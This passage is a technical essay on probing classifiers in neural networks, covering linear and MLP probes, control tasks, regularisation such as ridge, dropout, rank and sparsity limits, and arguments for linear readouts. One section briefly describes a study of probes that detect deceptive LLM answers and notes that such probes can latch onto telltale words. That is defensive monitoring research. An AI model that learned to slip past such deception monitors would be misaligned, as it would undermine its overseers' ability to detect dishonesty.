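# Limiting the complexity of probes: regularisation and the case for linear maps

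## What a probe is and why its complexity matters

A neural network turns every input into vectors of numbers at each layer, and nobody assigns those numbers a meaning in advance. Probing is a way to find out what information they contain. A researcher chooses a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict that property from one layer's vectors alone. These vectors are the network's representation of the input at that layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies of word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words in older language systems. Computer vision researchers proposed the same idea a year later.

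A probe's high score is weak evidence that the network has learned a property if the probe is powerful enough to compute the property itself from the network's representations. To limit this, researchers have either regularised the probe, which constrains the functions it learns during training, or restricted it to a linear map. Because the network is nonlinear, it may use information that a probe restricted in either way cannot find. Researchers disagree about how serious this limitation is.

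### Building a probe

The researcher freezes a trained network so that its weights no longer change, then runs a few thousand labelled inputs, or many more, through it. For each input, the researcher records the activation vector h at a chosen layer and the label y. The researcher then trains the probe on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest. Often, each layer gets its own probe. *LPASS* (2025), a study of language models used to find security flaws in code, describes this as typical and gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example of a property to predict.

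The linear probe computes

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b).

The matrix W has one row per class, so Wh + b is a list of class scores, each a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also keep the probe's training signal from flowing back into the network, and they compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points of a machine.

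An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer in between. With a single hidden layer it computes

p(y | h) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂),

where g is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, most often the ReLU, g(z) = max(0, z). Without g the two matrices would collapse into one and the probe would be linear again. With g, and with enough hidden units, the boundary between two classes can bend almost any way the data require, whereas the boundary of a linear probe is always flat.

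Even a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, if it has more weights than training examples. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post about large language models, describes linear probes trained on 2,400 statements, with 5,120 entries in each activation vector. On a copy of the network with shuffled weights, some probes scored below 50% on held-out statements, worse than chance, and the author attributed this to overfitting on quirks of a small data set. Alain and Bengio also worried about overfitting in the early layers of an image network, which have a few million activations each, so they gave their probes only a random subset of these.

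### Why success can mean little

Testing on held-out data can show that a probe has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it has learned the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training examples can learn any task the researcher sets. Let h = φ(x) be the representation of an input x. If no two inputs share the same h, φ has an inverse, so any label y = f(x) is also a function of h, namely f(φ⁻¹(h)). A probe strong enough to approximate that function will score well, whatever the network computed. For example, if a network copied its input unchanged, a good parser trained on the copy would find the grammatical structure of the sentences, even though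 the network had done no grammatical analysis.

The encoding is apparently lossless for a large class of language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and randomly drawn starting weights, and it holds after any finite number of training steps. The group also compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. Their algorithm SIPIT rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error, in about 28 seconds per prompt. They conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing.

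That conclusion holds for properties that the text itself determines, such as the tense of a verb, but it does not extend to others, such as whether the writer believed the sentence. The vectors can also be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest pair was 0.001 apart. SIPIT also differs from a probe because it runs the network on candidate tokens until the hidden state matches, while a probe has to learn the inverse map from examples. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of the same problem, attributes the difficulty to computing the text efficiently, since the hidden states already determine it.

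Probes can also score well on untrained networks. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it had any training. Passing the images through its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested sentence encoders, which are networks that compress a sentence into one vector. One task was to tell whether a word in the sentence had been replaced with an unsuitable one, for which guessing gives 50%. The probe reached 73.3% on an encoder with random weights and 73.2% on the same encoder after training on English–French translation. So a score well above chance does not show that training put the information there. Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem with control tasks, which give each word type a fixed random label, so that a probe can solve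 them only by memorising.

### Present, easy to read, or used

Belinkov complains that the literature describes good probe scores as signs of quality, readability or usability, often without defining these terms. Much of the confusion clears up if we separate three questions that people have used probes to answer. The first is whether the information is present in h, meaning that some probe, however powerful, could recover it. The second is whether it is easy to read, meaning that a simple probe could recover it. The third is whether the network uses it to produce its output.

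Mutual information, the usual measure of whether information is present, behaves differently from ease of reading. Each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the correct answer than that layer did. This is the data processing inequality. If probes measured mutual information, their scores could not rise with depth. Alain and Bengio found that they mostly rose in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Linear probes misclassified 99% of validation images from the raw pixels, 77% about halfway through the network, and 31% after its last block. The network was rearranging the information it already had about the class into a form that a linear classifier could read.

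A probe's success does not show that the network uses the property it predicts. Belinkov notes that the network and the probe are trained in separate steps, and that the network's original task plays no part in the probe's score. He cites experiments in which researchers held a property constant throughout a network's training data, so that it could not help with the task, and probes could still predict the property from the representations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines representation and use separately. A network linearly represents a feature at some layer if some W and b predict the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. To claim that the network uses the feature, one has to intervene on the representation and see the output change in the corresponding way.

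### A worked example

A toy case separates the three questions. Let two features a and b each take the value +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The network stores them along two perpendicular directions u and v of length one, so that

h = au + bv.

The probe's task is to decide whether a equals b. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem with the two labels swapped. The correct label is the product ab, which is +1 if the features agree and −1 if they differ.

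Any linear rule gives a score of the form s = αa + βb + c and answers "equal" when s is positive. Add up the scores of the two cases in which the features agree, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). The terms with α and β cancel and 2c remains. The two cases in which they differ also add up to 2c. A rule that got everything right would need the first sum to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. Three out of four is within reach, for instance with s = a + b − 1:

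| Case | Correct label ab | Linear score a + b − 1 | MLP score g(a + b) + g(−a − b) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b are both +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| only a is +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| only b is +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a and b are both −1 | +1 | −3 (wrong) | +1 |

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe on two classes, does not even find this rule. Define the margin of a case as the correct label times the score, so that it is positive when the answer is right. The loss for one case is log(1 + e^(−margin)), and the margin is

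ab(αa + βb + c) = αb + βa + c·ab,

because a² = b² = 1. Averaged over the four cases this is zero, whatever the weights. The loss is a strictly convex function of the margin, so its average is at least its value at the average margin, which is log 2, or about 0.69. Setting α, β and c to zero attains that value and nothing else does. The trained probe therefore has zero weights, gives both answers a probability of one half, and stays at chance. The rule that is right three times out of four has margins of 1, 1, 1 and −3 and an average loss of about 1.00. Its one confident mistake costs more than its three correct answers save.

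An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to compute ab. One applies the ReLU to (u + v)·h = a + b, and the other applies it to −a − b. Their outputs sum to |a + b|, which is 2 when the features agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives ab.

Now suppose that the network had computed the product itself and stored it along a third perpendicular direction w, so that h = au + bv + (ab)w. A linear probe that reads w gets every case right. Both versions of h contain the same information, since either one determines a and b, which determine ab. But the network now does the multiplication that the probe had to do before. An MLP probe can score perfectly on both versions, so its score alone doesn't show whether the network computed the product.

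Neither score measures what the network does next. Later layers might ignore w. They might also take the vector without w and use their own nonlinearities to compute the product, as the MLP probe does. In that case, a linear probe at this layer would miss a quantity that the output depends on.

Trained networks can fall in between. In the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter suggested that a network computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is active. In the notation used here, u shifts by a small amount εb along w, and the vector becomes au + bv + ε(ab)w. The network may have no use for this small product term, but a linear probe can read it by putting a weight of about 1/ε on w, if the noise in that direction is small enough. Another commenter tried to replicate the post's finding of linearly readable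 XORs on a different model. The probes there passed 90% on each of the two features but never exceeded 75% on their XOR, and the table shows that a probe can reach 75% without a product direction.

### Two opening positions

Alain and Bengio argued for linear probes on the grounds that a classifier's last layer is itself linear. The earlier layers therefore have to transform the data into a form that a linear map can separate, and a linear probe measures their progress. They illustrated their claim that "computational convenience matters" by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph helps a person who has to run from the lion.

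Conneau and colleagues built ten tasks, from sentence length to the order of clauses. They gave each one 100,000 training sentences so that multi-layer probes with many parameters could learn to extract properties that the sentence vectors might encode nonlinearly. Their main results come from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) with 50 to 200 hidden units. Logistic regression came close on most tasks, so they infer that a linear readout can extract most of the properties. For their encoder trained on English–French translation, the MLP beat logistic regression by more than three points on only three tasks: the depth of the parse tree (51.7% against 45.7%), the replaced word (73.2% against 69.9%) and the detection of swapped clauses (75.4% against 71.8%). They remark that these tasks arguably demand the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. The gains may mean that the vectors encode these properties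 nonlinearly, or that the stronger probe learns more of the task itself, and accuracy alone cannot show which.

Another of their results fits neither interpretation well. The probe correctly identified which of 1,000 candidate words a sentence contained in only 17.5% of cases, even though the encoder had been trained to reproduce its input sentence and so should have retained the words. With plain averages of word vectors, accuracy was 91.6%. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores the words in some complex way that their probe could not easily read. On this one task, logistic regression also did consistently better than the MLP, so a more complex probe does not always extract more information.

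According to Hewitt and Liang, MLP probes were at least as popular as linear ones by 2019, and there was little consensus on how to choose between them. Much of the later case for linear probes assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces of their representations. The strong version covers every feature a network uses, while the weak version, which Lee and colleagues find underlies most of the literature, covers only some. A linear probe can fail even where the hypothesis holds. For example, the vector au + bv represents both a and b linearly, but a linear probe cannot detect whether they agree. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a theoretical study, therefore treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate parts of the hypothesis.

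## How regularisation limits a probe

Researchers regularise probes for two reasons. The first is to help the probe generalise to new inputs when it is trained on only a few hundred labelled examples with thousands of dimensions. The second is to stop the probe from doing the task itself, so that its score reflects the network. A regularisation setting that achieves the first may not achieve the second.

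A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels. Suppose the n activation vectors are the rows of a matrix X, and the vector y holds their labels, each +1 or −1. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rows are linearly independent, the weights w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y give Xw = y, which matches every label. Logistic regression then has no finite solution. Once w separates the two classes, 2w fits better because it doubles every margin, so the weights grow without limit as training continues. The predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 even if the labels are noisy. Any amount of weight decay keeps the weights finite.

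The second aim needs more than this. Hewitt and Liang note that researchers usually regularise to close the gap between training and test accuracy, and that this does not make a probe selective. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The control task gives each word type a random label, which stays the same in the test sentences, so a probe that has memorised the labels of common words also labels those words correctly in the test sentences. Its test accuracy can therefore be close to its training accuracy even though it has used only the identity of each word.

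Tuning a probe for accuracy can conflict with limiting what it learns by itself. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) note that their linear probes have relatively few inputs and large training sets. Such probes underfit, so any regularisation should lower their test accuracy. Someone who tuned them for accuracy alone would choose no penalty, even if the probes were learning much of the task by themselves.

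### Removing functions or choosing among them

Some regularisation methods prevent a probe from learning certain decision rules, while others change only which rule training produces. Penalties on the size of the weights are the second kind, at least for a linear probe's decisions. Multiplying all the probe's weights and its bias term by the same small positive number does not move the boundary between the classes, so limiting their size rules out confident probabilities without ruling out any boundary.

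| Method | Change in training | Decision rules it removes | What it favours among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | add λ times the sum of squared weights | none | high-variance directions |
| Early stopping | stop after a set number of steps | none | high-variance directions |
| Dropout | set random inputs to zero | none | roughly as weight decay, after rescaling each input |
| L1 penalty | add λ times the sum of absolute weights | none | few activations |
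| Nuclear norm | add λ times the sum of W's singular values | none | few directions |
| Fewer examples | train on a subset | none | rules that few examples suffice to teach |
| Rank constraint | W = LR with inner size ℓ | those that need more than ℓ directions | nothing further |
| Sparse probe | at most k nonzero weights | those that need more than k neurons | nothing further |
| Narrow hidden layer | m hidden units in an MLP | those that need more than m units | nothing further |

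### Weight decay and the ridge formula

The effect of weight decay is easiest to calculate for a probe trained on squared error, which statisticians call ridge regression. With activations and labels centred on zero, so that the constant drops out, the probe minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

The singular value decomposition of X is a sum of terms sⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ. The vectors vⱼ are mutually perpendicular directions in activation space. Each uⱼ lists the positions of the n examples along vⱼ, scaled to length one. The squared singular value sⱼ² is the sum of the squared activations along vⱼ, which is n times their variance.

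Now write the weights as w = Σ cⱼvⱼ. The objective splits into a separate piece for each direction,

(uⱼᵀy − sⱼcⱼ)² + λcⱼ²,

plus a remainder that the weights cannot change. Setting the derivative with respect to cⱼ to zero gives cⱼ = sⱼuⱼᵀy / (sⱼ² + λ). The direction's contribution to the predictions is then

sⱼcⱼ = [sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)] · uⱼᵀy.

The bracket is the factor by which the penalty shrinks that direction, and it equals one when there is no penalty. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) derives the same formula with matrix algebra. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) adds that for any positive λ there is exactly one solution, even with more dimensions than examples, where unpenalised least squares has infinitely many.

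If two directions have s² = 100 and s² = 1, and λ = 10, ridge keeps 100/110 = 0.91 of the first direction's contribution and 1/11 = 0.09 of the second's. The sum of these factors, 1.0, is the probe's effective degrees of freedom. *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) describes degrees of freedom as the number of dimensions in which a model may vary. This is the number of variables in ordinary regression and the sum of the shrinkage factors in ridge regression. The probe in the example therefore has two weights but only as much freedom as an ordinary regression with one variable. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that a direction adds almost one degree of freedom if its variance term is far above λ and almost none if it is far below.

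Weight decay therefore favours high-variance directions, whether or not the network uses them. The next layer may multiply a low-variance direction by a large weight and ignore a high-variance one. Suppose an unpenalised probe drew equally on the two directions above. After the penalty, the first outweighs the second ten to one. If the property depends only on the second direction and the first contains noise that happens to match the training labels, the probe keeps 91% of the noise and 9% of the signal. The harm comes from shrinking the directions unequally, which tilts the boundary. Shrinking them all equally would leave the error rate unchanged because, as Wu and colleagues note, it does not depend on the length of w.

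These factors are exact only for squared error. In logistic regression, the penalty still adds λ to the curvature of the loss in every direction, so it has the most effect in directions where the data contribute little curvature.

### The penalty depends on the coordinates

Rescaling one direction of the activations by 1/10 doesn't change the information in the vector, but the probe then needs a weight ten times as large in that direction to produce the same scores, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times as large. In the example, shrinking the strong direction this way lowers its s² from 100 to 1 and its factor from 0.91 to 0.09, so the effective degrees of freedom fall from 1.0 to 0.18.

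The network's output need not change either. If the next layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, making the matching weights in that matrix ten times larger restores the original product exactly. An unpenalised linear probe can compensate for any invertible linear change of coordinates in the same way, but weight decay penalises any larger weights this requires.

Hastie shows that the ridge solution is the posterior mean of the weights when each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and the same variance. Ridge therefore implicitly assumes that a weight vector of a given length is equally plausible in every direction. Whether this is reasonable depends on the scale of each activation, which training does not set to suit a probe.

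A common remedy is to standardise the activations by dividing each one by its standard deviation before fitting the probe. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, call normalising the columns of X standard practice and note that the statistical package glmnet does it by default. This cancels any rescaling of a single activation, but not a rescaling along a direction that mixes several. For example, two standardised activations with a correlation of 0.98 have a variance of 1.98 along the diagonal where they rise together and 0.02 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. With 100 examples and λ = 10, the shrinkage factors are 0.95 and 0.17, so the penalty still favours what the two activations have in common over their difference.

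Whitening rotates and rescales the activations until all directions have the same variance, which makes all the ridge factors equal. If the classes are balanced, the penalty then only scales the scores down, without changing any decision. Whitening also magnifies directions that contain little but noise, and when there are more dimensions than examples, some directions have no measured variance to rescale. Weight decay helps a probe generalise because it treats directions unequally, and this unequal treatment depends on the coordinates, so there is no way to keep the benefit without the bias.

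### Early stopping and dropout

Early stopping produces nearly the same bias without a penalty term. Gradient descent on squared error fits the high-variance directions first, so a probe that starts from zero weights and stops early has barely fitted the others. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, calculate the shrinkage exactly for infinitely small steps. After training time t, the shrinkage factor for direction j is 1 − exp(−t·sⱼ²/n). They match this to ridge by setting t to the inverse of the penalty, which is n/λ in the notation used here. The factors for the two directions in the example are then 1.00 and 0.10, compared with 0.91 and 0.09 under ridge. With this match, the expected squared error in the weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge.

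Early stopping matches an L2 penalty less closely for logistic regression, which most probes use. Wu and colleagues prove that each early-stopped solution has a counterpart with an L2 penalty whose direction differs by at most 45 degrees and whose length differs by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. Two probes 45 degrees apart can be quite different. In their simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the test loss and test error were both small at a well-chosen stopping time, and both grew once training had fitted all the labels. The best stopping time in their theorem depends on the true weights, so in practice a researcher has to find it with held-out data.

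Dropout sets each input activation to zero with probability φ at every training step and divides the surviving ones by 1 − φ, so that the average stays the same. For squared error, the average loss over all these random deletions is

‖y − Xw‖² + [φ/(1 − φ)] Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖² wⱼ²,

where xⱼ is the column of X for activation j. This is weight decay with a separate strength for each activation. Rescaling an activation by 1/10 multiplies wⱼ² by 100 and divides ‖xⱼ‖² by 100, and the penalty stays the same. *A Bayesian encourages dropout* (2014) calls this invariance a desirable property that the usual L2 penalty lacks. It has the same limit as standardising, since it covers only changes to one activation at a time.

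Dropout on a logistic probe also differs from weight decay in that it only lightly penalises large weights on rare but informative activations. Wager and colleagues derive an approximate penalty in which each squared weight is multiplied by xᵢⱼ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and summed over the examples, where xᵢⱼ is the value of activation j on example i and pᵢ is the predicted probability for that example. A large weight therefore adds little to the penalty if its activation is zero on most examples and makes the prediction confident on the rest. They simulated 50 rare but informative features among 1,000 uninformative ones, with 75 training examples. On test examples where a rare feature was active, dropout reached 73% accuracy and weight decay 66%.

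This helps classify documents, but it may be a drawback in a probe. A feature that marks one uncommon word is rare and highly informative, and a probe can use it to memorise that word's label. Activations in most layers are seldom exactly zero, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to them. Still, Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, which they describe as the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably make MLP probes selective.

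### Limiting the number of directions

The rank constraint is a hard limit. Instead of training W directly, the researcher trains two smaller matrices, L with ℓ columns and R with ℓ rows, and sets W = LR. The probe predicts from only the ℓ numbers in Rh, so any two inputs with the same Rh get the same prediction. With 45 classes and 1,000 activations, the full W has 45,000 entries, while L and R at rank 10 have 10,450 in total.

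Unlike weight decay, a rank constraint does not depend on the coordinates. If an invertible matrix M turns h into Mh, then RM⁻¹ recovers the same ℓ numbers from Mh that R recovered from h. A direction along which the representations vary little also counts no more towards the rank than one along which they vary a lot. But the constraint does not limit a probe with two classes, such as true and false. Only the difference between its two rows of weights matters, so it never needs a rank above one, and a single direction is enough to fit any two-class labels on linearly independent inputs.

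A rank constraint is also awkward to optimise, because the loss is no longer convex in L and R together. Pimentel and colleagues therefore also use the nuclear norm ‖W‖\*, the sum of the singular values of W, and train the probe to minimise

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖\*.

To compare the methods, suppose the loss is half the squared distance between W and a best-fitting matrix with singular values 5, 2 and 0.5. A rank limit of two leaves 5, 2 and 0. A nuclear norm penalty with λ = 1 subtracts one from each value, stopping at zero, and leaves 4, 1 and 0. Weight decay shrinks the weakest direction but never removes it, so a penalty of half the sum of squared weights leaves 2.5, 1 and 0.25.

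*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova et al., 2021) gives a practical reason to choose the nuclear norm over rank. The rank of W cannot exceed the number of classes, so there are few settings to compare, whereas the nuclear norm varies continuously. For a two-class probe with a single row of weights, however, the nuclear norm is the length of that row, and penalising it has much the same effect as weight decay.

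The two methods are also easy to confuse in code. Hastie reports that weight decay on two factor matrices leads to the same solution as a nuclear norm penalty on their product, provided the factors are large enough. Someone who trains L and R with ordinary weight decay is therefore penalising the nuclear norm of W, perhaps without knowing it. Pimentel and colleagues make a related mistake when they derive their penalty from a normal distribution over matrices. That distribution corresponds to weight decay, but they equate the square of the nuclear norm with tr(WᵀW), the sum of the squared singular values. For singular values of 3 and 4, the squared nuclear norm is 49 and tr(WᵀW) is 25.

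### Sparse probes and single neurons

An L1 penalty, λΣ|wⱼ|, sets some weights to exactly zero because shrinking a weight by a given amount lowers the penalty equally, however small the weight already is. Under weight decay, the same shrinkage lowers the penalty less as the weight nears zero. According to *Ridge Regression and Provable Deterministic Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2018), when there are more dimensions than examples, an L1 penalty selects at most as many activations as there are examples. The elastic net adds some weight decay to the L1 penalty, which helps when several activations are nearly copies of one another.

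Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limit the probe directly by allowing at most k nonzero weights. They argue that so little capacity keeps the probe from memorising the task or building its own representation of it. Choosing the neurons is hard because there are about 167 billion possible sets of three among 10,000 neurons. They first keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two classes. For small k, they then use an exact algorithm to find the best subset of these. For larger k, they retrain the probe repeatedly, keeping only the neurons with the largest weights each time.

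Limiting the number of neurons a probe can use makes sense only if individual neurons are meaningful. Rotating the activation space does not change a probe's weight decay penalty or its rank, but it can make a probe that needed one coordinate need all of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore probe the neurons inside a transformer's MLP layers, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. They see no reason to expect sparsity in the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, because the network does not apply such a function to each of the stream's coordinates.

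They trained these probes for more than 100 features on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some features needed only one neuron, such as one that was active almost only on French text. Holding the French neuron at zero raised the average loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. Other features needed several neurons. For example, the summed activations of three neurons, each of which responded to many unrelated phrases, separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations.

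But accuracy can jump between k = 1 and k = 3 for more than one reason. The network may spread one feature over several shared neurons, as with "social security". It may also have separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer, which a probe for living female soccer players would itself combine. Even a probe with k = 1 can be misread. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95. Yet less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the probing data to lower the score noticeably. Sparse probes can also skip important neurons that duplicate others, so the chosen set can't be treated as a full list of the neurons that represent a feature.

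### Narrow hidden layers and smaller training sets

The simplest hard limit on an MLP probe is its number of hidden units, m. The first matrix has m rows, so the probe's score depends on at most m directions and can bend only where one of the m units switches on or off. A two-class probe with a single ReLU unit cannot do better than a flat boundary, because its score only rises or only falls along one direction. Two units are enough to decide whether two features agree, as in the earlier worked example. A narrow layer limits how much a probe can memorise, but it does not stop the probe from combining features that the network keeps separate.

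Training a probe on fewer examples leaves the set of functions it can represent unchanged. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for every word type. Fewer examples give a probe less chance to learn the task by memorising words, but they also make it easier for a probe with thousands of weights to fit chance patterns in the sample.

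### Choosing the strength

Most of these methods require researchers to choose a number, and they usually choose it to serve the first aim. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which tests probes that tell deceptive answers from honest ones, describes a typical procedure. At each layer, a logistic regression probe with an L2 penalty reads the activations at the last token of the answer. Three-fold cross-validation selects C, which in common software is the inverse of the penalty's strength, from 0.01 (the strictest setting), 0.1, 1 and 10. For each value, it trains the probe on two thirds of the data, scores it on the remaining third, and repeats this with each third held out in turn. It then keeps the C with the best average score.

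This procedure does not serve the second aim. If all three parts of the data contain the same telltale words, a probe that learns these words scores well on each part, so cross-validation will not select a stricter penalty to stop it from learning them.

The same study fits probes on only the first k principal components, the directions of highest variance, with k from 1 to 50. This amounts to a ridge penalty with a sharp cutoff, which keeps the first k directions in full and removes the rest. The selection does not use the labels, so it can discard a low-variance direction that contains the answer.

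Hewitt and Liang instead hand-picked settings that gave high selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues built Probe-Ably, software that trains probes at many levels of complexity and plots their accuracy and selectivity against complexity. They find a difference between two representations more convincing if it persists across the range. They also advise comparing representations of the same size where possible, because a smaller one may reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe and so look better than it is.

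## Arguments that a probe should be linear

With regularisation, researchers must still decide how strict to be. A linear probe fixes the type of function in advance, but simplicity alone doesn't explain why linear is the right type. Researchers have given three reasons for choosing it: the network's next stage also reads its input linearly, linear probes don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and a linear probe yields a direction that people can inspect, compare and edit.

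### The next stage reads linearly

Neuroscientists used this reasoning before transformers existed. In 2007, James DiCarlo and David Cox described visual recognition as a process of untangling. The signals from the eye contain the information that separates a face from a car, but in a form no simple rule can use. Successive brain areas transform the signals until a weighted sum of many neurons' activity, compared with a threshold, can distinguish the two. A neuron further along can compute roughly that sum, so a linear classifier is a plausible stand-in for whatever processes the signals next.

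Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, report that the vast majority of cognitive neuroscience studies use linear maps to relate brain data to features of interest. Many of these studies apply a chosen nonlinear function to the stimulus and then fit a linear map from the result to the brain data, so the nonlinearity is in the features and the fitted map can add little computation of its own. Better computing methods have removed most of the practical obstacles to nonlinear maps, so linear maps now need a theoretical justification. In *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky advise machine learning researchers to choose how expressive a probe should be based on their research goal. By that standard, the linear readout argument applies when the goal is to find out what the next stage can use, but not when it is to find out everything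 the representation contains.

Transformers are designed so that attention heads, MLP layers and the output layer each begin with a linear step. Let h be the vector at one position in the residual stream. An attention head, the component that copies information between positions, first computes W_Q h, W_K h and W_V h. The first two determine which positions it copies from, and the third determines what it copies. An MLP layer computes W₁h + b₁ before applying its nonlinear function. The output layer multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

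Most transformers also normalise h before each of these steps, typically by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ(h), which is not a linear operation. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that a feature stored along a fixed direction still lies along a fixed direction after normalisation, with its size divided by σ(h). Because σ(h) varies between inputs, a feature with the same size in h can be above a fixed threshold for one input and below it for another after normalisation. A probe that imitates the next stage should therefore read the normalised vector.

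### A theorem about linear interfaces

Saurez and colleagues argue that these linear steps force features into fixed directions. They call a feature f communicable if it takes the same value in several contexts and some weighted sum of a linear interface's outputs recovers it. For an interface with matrix M, such as the unembedding, this means that there is a vector φ with

φᵀM h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

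where g turns the feature's value into a number. Setting w = Mᵀφ gives w·h(c) = g(f(c)). If two contexts share the same value of f, then w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0, so their vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about f lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

Most of this conclusion follows from the definition, because if a linear map recovers f in every context, then f is linearly decodable and w is the probe. We still need to show that the features a transformer uses are communicable in this sense. Saurez and colleagues offer an argument from capacity. A model with about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions cannot give each token its own perpendicular direction, so they argue that the best solution builds each token's direction from a smaller set of shared feature directions. Their proof compares this solution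 only with giving every token a separate direction, so it does not rule out other arrangements.

They tested whether different descriptions of the same thing share a direction. If they do, the vector for "France" should point the same way as the vector for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For each attention head in LLaMA3-8B, they compared the vector for a class word with the average vectors of such descriptions. On four datasets, the word matched its own class better than the others in 86.0% to 97.6% of heads, according to the figures for each dataset, though their running text gives a range of 89.6% to 98.6%.

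The best head classified animals into six groups with 84% accuracy and sentences into six emotions with 52%, using only the directions of the class words and no training. In GPT-2 Small, the best heads reached 25% and 17%, where guessing gives about 17%. These figures come from the best of hundreds of heads, so they overstate how well the method works. The results support the idea that larger models have shared directions for some common concepts. The study doesn't compare linear probes with nonlinear ones, so it doesn't show whether these models also use information in other forms.

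Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear output layer. The MLP head reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the linear probe recovered some information about the answer. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier studies had found in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The linear probe also succeeded in all of those runs and no others.

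Saurez and colleagues conclude that a linear output layer requires linear structure, while an MLP head only permits it. The claim about linear output layers needs no experiment at the last layer, because a linear head that is right 95% of the time is itself a linear probe with 95% accuracy. The claim about MLP heads matters more for probing, because every layer of an ordinary transformer contains nonlinear components, and these can use information that a linear probe mostly fails to recover.

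### A whole layer is a nonlinear reader

The linear readout argument holds for a single neuron or a single token's score, each of which starts from one weighted sum of h. But an MLP layer computes thousands of weighted sums and passes each through a nonlinear function before adding them up. A network can therefore use a quantity that no single weighted sum of h captures.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that does this. Two of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and two hidden units compute g(x₁ − x₂) and g(x₂ − x₁), where g is the ReLU. Both units are 0 if the inputs agree, and exactly one is 1 if they differ. As in the XOR example, no linear probe on the inputs can classify whether they agree, although the network computes this with only two linear reads and a ReLU. A linear probe on the hidden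 units can, because their sum is 0 if the inputs agree and 1 if they differ.

A defender of linear probes could answer that researchers should probe one step later. The network computes whether the inputs agree at that step, and a linear probe can decode the result afterwards. This works in the small network, but in a transformer the MLP layer's second matrix mixes the hidden units before they reach the residual stream. The quantity may affect the output without ever being linearly decodable from that stream, so researchers would have to probe the hidden units as well.

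Attention creates a similar gap. The score that determines how much position i copies from position j is, up to a constant factor,

(W_Q hᵢ)·(W_K hⱼ) = hᵢᵀ W_QᵀW_K hⱼ.

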